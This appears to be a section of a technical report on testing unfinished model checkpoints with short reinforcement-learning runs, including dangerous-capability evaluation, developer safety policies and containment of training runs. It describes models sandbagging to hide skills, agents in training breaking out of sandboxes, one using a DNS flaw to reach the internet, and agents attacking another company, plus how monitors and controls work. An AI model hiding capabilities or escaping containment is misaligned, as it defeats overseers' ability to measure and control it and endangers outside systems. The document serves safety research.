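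If a checkpoint can't produce a valid tool call at all, a developer may have to use examples. The examples should be few, show the call format on trivial tasks, and be identical for every checkpoint. A control run with the same examples and no RL will show how much of the gain comes from the examples.

### Longer tasks

Recent work on software and terminal tasks includes no clear case of RL applied directly to a model that has only been pretrained, partly because papers use "base" loosely. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) describes RL on 37,484 synthetic tasks, starting from the "released base weights" of Qwen3.5-27B, but it tests its models in "non-thinking mode", which normally exists only after post-training. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes DeepSWE, an earlier 32-billion-parameter software agent, as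 trained "from scratch using pure RL", but does not name its starting checkpoint.

Other projects begin with SFT. *SWE-Master* (2026) trains software agents on long worked examples before RL. *T1* (2026) measures the contributions of SFT and RL separately on terminal tasks, starting from a 122-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model that it also calls a base. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, SFT added 5.6 points and RL a further 14.6. On a benchmark of longer tasks, SFT raised average reward from 18.9 to 23.6 and RL raised it to 27.9, so SFT contributed slightly more than half of the gain. This fits the expectation that a reward at the end of a task teaches less as tasks get longer, but the evidence comes from one model on two benchmarks with different scoring.

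Pretraining data also affects RL on multi-step tool use. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares two base models, one pretrained with examples of tool use and one without, that received the same supervised training before RL. RL was more stable and reached higher scores on the model pretrained with tool use. A developer who adds such data partway through pretraining should therefore expect the response to RL to jump, as it did when Mao and colleagues' checkpoints entered mid-training.

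These tests are much shorter than the tasks current agents handle. The math runs above allowed between 1 and 20 tool calls, while *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) tests its models on software tasks with up to 200 or 250 turns, after SFT on about 430,000 agent rollouts. AIME contestants get three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes per problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours or more, about 80 times as long as an AIME problem.

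### What a short run misses

Short runs are most likely to miss skills that need long exploration, because the first success may come long after step 200. Reward can also jump late on single-answer tasks, but on long tasks each rollout takes longer, so the developer has fewer of them.

A base model can also fail a tool-use test because it doesn't know the tool's format, even if it has the skill being tested. Python code followed by its output is common on the web, so a base model has a good chance of using that format correctly. It is much less likely to have seen a developer's own syntax for calling a search engine or a file editor. For this reason, Xue and colleagues avoided chat templates and put a plain-English label before the interpreter's output. A developer testing early checkpoints should do the same, and could present other tools as Python functions so that the model needs to know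 only one format.

Planning is harder to elicit. When the only reward comes at the end, training favours whichever strategy earns it soonest, which in *Agent RL Scaling Law* was a single tool call. Xue and colleagues also warn that the final reward pushes models back towards single-turn answers. A short run may therefore show a clear gain in tool use without testing whether the checkpoint can carry out a ten-step plan. Tasks that are impossible in one call would prevent this shortcut, but early checkpoints may then earn no reward. Including tasks that need two, three and five calls gives the model something to learn from at each length.

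### What a failure shows

An agent can fail because of the environment, the training or the checkpoint. Li and colleagues first ran the model's code in the same environment as the training system, where a crash in that code could stop the whole run, and then moved it to a separate sandbox. If a sandbox times out under load, the grader would mark correct work as wrong, which is harder to notice than a crash. The sandbox should also be isolated from real systems, because agents in training have sometimes broken out.

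| What the developer finds | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A known correct solution earns no reward | Broken environment or grader | Repair it and restart every run |
| A strong finished model fails too | Tasks too hard, or unclear instructions | Easier tasks, or a rewritten prompt |
| The checkpoint rarely makes a valid call | Unfamiliar format | A format closer to web text |
| Reward rises, then collapses | Unstable training | Leave out rollouts with void turns |
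| Calls are valid, but most rollouts reach the turn limit | Limit too low, or aimless behaviour | Read the rollouts, then raise the limit |
| All of the above are ruled out | Missing skill, or too little training | One much longer run |

Even then, a failed task doesn't show which step the checkpoint couldn't do. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) points out that two models given the same task take different actions and so end up in different situations. One may fail before reaching the hard step, and the other at the step itself.

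Starting every checkpoint from the same point removes this difference. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) does this for base models, without RL. It takes the first few steps of an instruction-tuned model's attempt, checks that they don't reveal the solution, and has each base model continue from there. These steps work like a few-shot prompt, since they show the model how the interaction goes and may point it to the relevant files.

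A developer can use the same method to locate a failure by starting the checkpoint at several points along a successful attempt. Suppose the checkpoint finishes a 20-step task 60% of the time when it starts at step 15, 30% when it starts at step 10, and never when it starts at step 1. It can do the later work, and the difficulty is either the opening steps or the total length. If it fails even with one step left, it probably can't do that step, and longer training on the whole task would be a poor way to teach it. Starting partway through gives the checkpoint help, so the developer should report those results separately from attempts that begin at step 1.

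## Checking an unfinished model for dangerous capabilities

Developers worry about skills that people, or the model itself, could use to do great harm, such as breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and automating AI research. They mostly test for these skills when a model is finished or nearly finished. A short RL run on a checkpoint could give an earlier reading, but developers could easily trust a low score from such a run too much.

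### Why test before training ends

Pretraining a large model takes weeks or months, and tightening the security around its weights can take as long. If the developer first tests the model seriously at the end of pretraining, it may already hold weights that a thief could train further for misuse. Some risks are also "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment tests missed and that it first saw when its own staff used a new model.

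A base checkpoint also has the advantage that developers haven't yet trained it to refuse dangerous requests. In a finished model, refusals can hide a skill unless the testers use a version without that training.

The developer mainly wants to know whether training can safely continue under the current safeguards, which means ruling out a dangerous skill. Ranking checkpoints, the easiest use of a short run, doesn't help much here, because the better of two checkpoints may still be harmless. A forecast of the final score would be useful but is unreliable beyond about twice the length of the run.

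### What the developers and the EU code require

No major developer's published policy requires a short RL run on checkpoints. Most of these policies call for some testing before release, but they differ in how clearly they cover a model still in training.

Anthropic used to set the most specific rules. The first version of its policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the early method also called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full skill in a test. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU hours to train DeepSeek-V3, so 1% would be about 28,000. That would be enough for more than two dozen short runs, each using a hundredth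 of the GPU hours of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement-learning run.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the 1% figure with a general requirement to match the effort it would expect from an adversary. It also scheduled full assessments at every "4× Effective Compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements". Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. Within a single pretraining run, fourfold spacing would put one test at a quarter of the planned compute and another at the end.

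The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and has no such interval. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers released models, as well as internally deployed models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as those that do large-scale research on their own. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining would normally fall outside both groups. The policy commits Anthropic to "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, but does not mention using RL or fine-tuning in a test.

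OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach its High capability level. Models that reach the Critical level also need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks during development", according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI can only meet this second requirement on time if it learns during development that a model is close to Critical, which is a good reason to test checkpoints. The *Preparedness Framework* matches the strength of the test to the access outsiders will have. Its example is fine-tuning the model when OpenAI plans to release the weights. Later OpenAI documents on the safety of training runs mention RL as a source of risk, not as a way of testing.

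Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* commits the company to protocols that detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle". The phrase is broad enough to include checkpoints, but it doesn't specify how often to test them or how much to train them first. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations and says it applies protections before a model reaches a threshold.

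The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring tests during training. Signatories carry out lighter evaluations at trigger points defined in advance, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. In full evaluations, they must match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage, and the code lists fine-tuning among the methods without singling out RL. The lighter evaluations don't have to meet that standard, so a developer could follow the code while testing its checkpoints only with prompts. The code is voluntary, as the Georgetown research centre CSET notes, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

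Companies may also interpret their legal duties as applying only to deployed models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the EU rules and a Californian law, applies to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

Late in 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed controlling pretraining itself by having companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. They would set the limits mainly by perplexity (e raised to the power of the pretraining loss), along with other evaluations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A short RL run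 measures some of those gains, so it could be one of the other evaluations, particularly after a change in the data, when Mao and colleagues saw the response to RL jump.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open model

The closest published precedent comes from OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI can't stop others from training the released model for harmful purposes, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested what such training could achieve before the release. They fine-tuned gpt-oss, partly with RL, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls this method malicious fine-tuning.

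The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3 and with open-weight models from other developers, which an attacker could already download. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below the High level in both areas. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than the other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what open models could do. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

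The comparison with o3 is the most useful part of the design for testing checkpoints. A score on a dangerous-capability test is hard to interpret without the score of a reference model whose risk the developer has already assessed. The best reference would be a base checkpoint from an older model whose finished version turned out to be safe enough. If the new checkpoint scores well above the old one after the same short run, the developer has grounds for concern even if both scores are low. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

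But gpt-oss was a finished model that OpenAI had already trained to reason and use tools. Fine-tuning it showed how far a capable model could go in two areas. A base checkpoint must first learn to mark an answer and make a valid tool call, which could use up much of a short run. Wallace and colleagues also answered a question about release, after OpenAI had finished training the model. A checkpoint still has the rest of pretraining and all later training ahead of it, so a low score is much weaker evidence about the finished model.

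### Recovering skills that researchers hid on purpose

When a run doesn't reveal a dangerous skill, the developer usually can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the run failed to bring it out. Researchers have addressed this by hiding a skill in a model, so they know it is there, and testing whether training brings it back.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skill without the password. Training on a few high-quality worked examples was often enough to restore it fully, and training on one hidden skill could restore others. RL with only a score for each attempt also often worked, but the researchers warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good examples.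 Such examples may be unavailable if the model's hidden skill exceeds that of the people testing it.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues later developed a more robust way of hiding a model's skills. Prompting could still recover the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task only fine-tuning could. They recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can use it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training on a single correct example consistently restored full performance, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a gain did not show that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

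That last result matters less to a developer looking for danger than to one looking for deception, because if a single example is enough to make a model dangerous, the developer has a problem whether or not the model was hiding the skill. A model that deliberately underperforms could also make a checkpoint's test results too low, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists this behavior among the areas where OpenAI lacks mature tests.

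These experiments probably make recovery look easier than it would be on an early checkpoint. The hidden skills were fully formed, and the training only had to undo the hiding. A half-trained checkpoint may have parts of a skill that it has never combined, as with the two models that knew both of Qu's string operations and still scored zero after RL. The recovery studies also trained on tasks that are easy to grade, and not every dangerous skill is.

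### Containing the run

RL on a dangerous skill makes a model better at it, and RL with tools lets the model act while it is learning. OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that this can go wrong. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). On September 20, a model in training used a flaw in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

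On September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI developers can't yet make them as rigorous as those industries do.

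Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, developers would attack their own sandboxes with checkpoints from frontier runs, keep records that nobody can alter, and track whether models recognise that they are in a test. Exceeding set limits on this recognition would block the run. The guidelines cover only RL training, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Several senior managers would review each case, and any one could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

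A 200-step test on an early checkpoint might not count as a frontier run. OpenAI's August rules have a similar gap, because they require monitoring for all RL training and evaluation that involves tools, but only for models at least as capable as its Sol model. A developer runs the test because it doesn't know how capable the checkpoint might become, so a low prompted score can't justify exempting the test. It would be safer to base the controls on what the finished model will probably be able to do.

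The containment a run needs also depends on what the model can access during it. The table shows how OpenAI's published rules apply to three kinds of checkpoint test.

| Type of run | What could go wrong | Reasonable controls |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers, which a program compares with a key | Someone copies the trained weights | Strict access to the weights and the results |
| Code, which a program runs against tests | The model's code attacks the grader or the machine it runs on | All of the above, plus an isolated sandbox with no network |
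| Several steps with tools | The model gets out through a shared service or over many small steps | All of the above, plus virtual machines, no internet for the whole cluster, monitoring of every rollout, and a tested way to stop the run |

The middle row is easy to overlook because the model has no tools in a programming run. But the grader still executes whatever the model writes, including the broken and strange programs of an early checkpoint.

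Monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, by OpenAI's August estimate, so the developer should budget for it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. OpenAI also has a central control that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports.

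The trained copy remains a risk after the run. Once the tests are complete, the developer should delete it, including any LoRA adapter, or protect it as strictly as a finished model with that skill. An adapter is useless without the checkpoint, but at rank 1 it is only a few megabytes, so it is much easier to copy than the model. The developer can reduce the risk further by training on harmless tasks that need similar skills and using the dangerous tasks only for testing. The score will then understate what training on the dangerous tasks could achieve, so this method is better for early warning than for ruling a skill out.

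### Cheap early warning or false comfort

Prompting alone can miss much of what a checkpoint can do, which is the case for testing it with a short reinforcement-learning run. On Mao and colleagues' lookup task, a short run raised one checkpoint's accuracy from near zero to nearly perfect. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations under the first version of its policy lacked much simpler techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it considered the risk of badly underestimating the model low.

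The argument against these checks is that managers may treat a low score as permission to continue training. But a score can go out of date quickly if the training data changes, as when Mao and colleagues' model began to respond to RL on Python exercises at the start of mid-training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its assessment.

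An attacker could also distill from a stronger model, which can achieve far more than even a long run of direct RL, as it did with Qwen2.5-32B. A 200-step run without worked examples therefore falls well short if the developer has to match what a realistic attacker could do.

Bayes' rule shows how much a negative result should change a developer's mind. Suppose that before the test the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the checkpoint could acquire a dangerous skill with modest training. Let s be the chance that the run reveals the skill if it is there, and assume that the run never reports a skill that isn't. After a negative result, the chance that the skill is there is

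$$\frac{0.2\,(1-s)}{0.2\,(1-s)+0.8}$$

| Chance that the run reveals the skill if it is there | Chance that the skill is there after a negative result |
|---|---|
| 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 75% | 6% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

With a weak test, a negative result hardly changes the estimate. For a rare but catastrophic skill, even 2.4% may be too high.

A developer can estimate s with recovery experiments, hiding known skills in copies of a model and counting how often its short run finds them. If the run recovers all of 10 hidden skills, the developer can be 95% confident only that s is above about 74%. Recovering 30 out of 30 would raise that bound to about 90%. For the reasons above, hidden skills are probably easier to find than half-formed ones, so these figures are optimistic. Seed failures, late jumps in reward and the difficulty of long tool-use tasks all lower s further, and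 nobody has measured s for base checkpoints.

The early-warning view is still better if the developer treats positive and negative results differently. A positive result is useful and takes only a short run to get, and a negative result does harm only if someone relies on it.

### What to do with each result

A positive result shows that the checkpoint can reach at least the measured score after a small amount of training. The developer should first check that the gain didn't come from better formatting or recalled test answers. If the gain is real, it doesn't matter much whether the run uncovered the skill or taught it, since anyone who obtained the weights could do the same training. The developer then has grounds to protect the weights more strictly, run the full set of dangerous-capability tests, and decide whether to pause pretraining until safeguards are ready. The result doesn't prove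 that the model could cause real harm, because the test tasks only approximate what an attacker would need to do.

The finished model will probably be at least as capable as the checkpoint, though one positive run does not guarantee this. Training the model later to refuse dangerous requests would not remove the concern if other people will be able to fine-tune it.

A negative result applies only to the run the developer did. It is stronger evidence if the same recipe succeeds on a harmless skill of similar length and difficulty at the same checkpoint, because that rules out a broken grader or too low a learning rate. If the recipe also fails on the harmless skill, the developer should discard the negative result.

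A developer should try to overturn a negative result before relying on it for a decision such as keeping lighter security. This means using a much longer reinforcement-learning run, worked examples from the strongest model available, and testers who gain nothing from a low score. If the testers still find nothing, it is reasonable to conclude that this checkpoint lacks the capability. The developer should still schedule another test for no later than the next doubling of pretraining tokens or the next change in the data, and should test the finished model in full.
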